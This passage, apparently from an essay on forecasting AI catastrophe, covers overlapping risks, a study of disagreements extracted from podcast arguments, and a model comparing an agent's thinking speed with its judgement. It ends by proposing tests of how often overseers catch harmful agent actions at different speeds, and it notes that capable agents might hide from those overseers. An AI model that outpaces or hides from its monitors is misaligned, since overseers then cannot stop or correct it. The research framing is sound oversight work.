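The overlap affects what a government should do. In the example, preventing every AI catastrophe would also cut the nanotechnology figure from 5% to 2%. But if Bostrom was right that an aligned superintelligence would help defend against nanotechnology, doing without superintelligence could raise the remaining 2%. To compare policies, forecasters would have to estimate the danger from nanotechnology separately for worlds with and without superintelligence.

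They would also have little to check their estimates against. If a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days, anyone can count how many were wet, but nobody can do this for human extinction. Forecasts of new technologies can be checked once their dates pass, but they may prove badly wrong, as Yudkowsky's prediction of a nanotechnological war by 2015 did. People can estimate the risk of an unprecedented event from its causes, but then they have to agree on how those causes work.

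### What people disagree about

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the premises behind opposing views. They used language models to extract arguments about AI from episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast up to March 2026. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and found 7,526 pairs with contradictory conclusions.

For each pair, they looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the two sides settled everything else. About 40% of these were about cause and effect, and 26% were about what will happen. Only 19% were about present facts, although factual premises made up 39% of the arguments. Just 11% were about values, and both sides mostly wanted to avoid the same outcomes.

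The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy disagree about whether AI's abilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. LeCun expects gradual progress, with countermeasures developing alongside it. Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of systems that keep improving and changing themselves. Four of their other disagreements depend on this question of pace. They also disagree about whether society could recover from a catastrophic failure.

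One podcast's guests are not a representative sample of experts, and they may have reasons they do not mention in interviews. The extraction seems fairly reliable, since two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 arguments they checked. The results suggest that better evidence about causes could narrow the dispute. But LeCun and Yampolskiy were arguing about how quickly AI improves. Two people could agree on that and still disagree about how dangerous it would be for a finished system to think a hundred times faster than its overseers.

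### The missing estimate

None of these polls or analyses isolates the effect of cognitive speed. To do that, researchers would have to compare systems with the same abilities, goals and permissions but different speeds.

Adding thinking time to Luuk's model shows why the comparison matters. Let an ordinary agent think for nine days before each test, and let s be its speed-up factor. The average wait for a useful discovery is

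(9/s + length of test) / π

Suppose again that 10% of the hypotheses are useful. The table compares an ordinary agent, with β = 0.1, to one that thinks 100 times faster and one that chooses better, with β = 0.9.

| Agent | Wait if each test takes 1 day | Wait if each test takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53 days | 574 days |
| 100 times faster, same judgement | 6 days | 527 days |
| Same speed, better judgement | 11 days | 120 days |

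The faster agent wins when tests are quick, but when they are slow, speed saves only about 8% of the time, while better judgement saves nearly 80%. A forecast that combined speed and judgement into a single measure of "AI progress" could therefore be roughly right about the danger from cyberattack but badly wrong about nanotechnology.

Researchers could measure part of the effect of speed with existing systems. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest replacing the question of whether AI will cause extinction with narrower ones, such as how often overseers detect a particular dangerous behaviour in time to stop it. In a sealed test network, researchers could run the same agent with the same tools and instructions and vary the delay between its actions. If overseers stopped 90% of harmful attempts at the slowest speed and 60% at the fastest, the difference would be due to speed. The CSIS crisis games,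 which randomly varied what players knew about a rival's AI, could also randomly vary how fast that AI acted.

Researchers would have to repeat these tests as agents improved, because more capable agents might also be better at hiding. They also could not run the tests for nanotechnology, because no assemblers exist for an agent to misuse.
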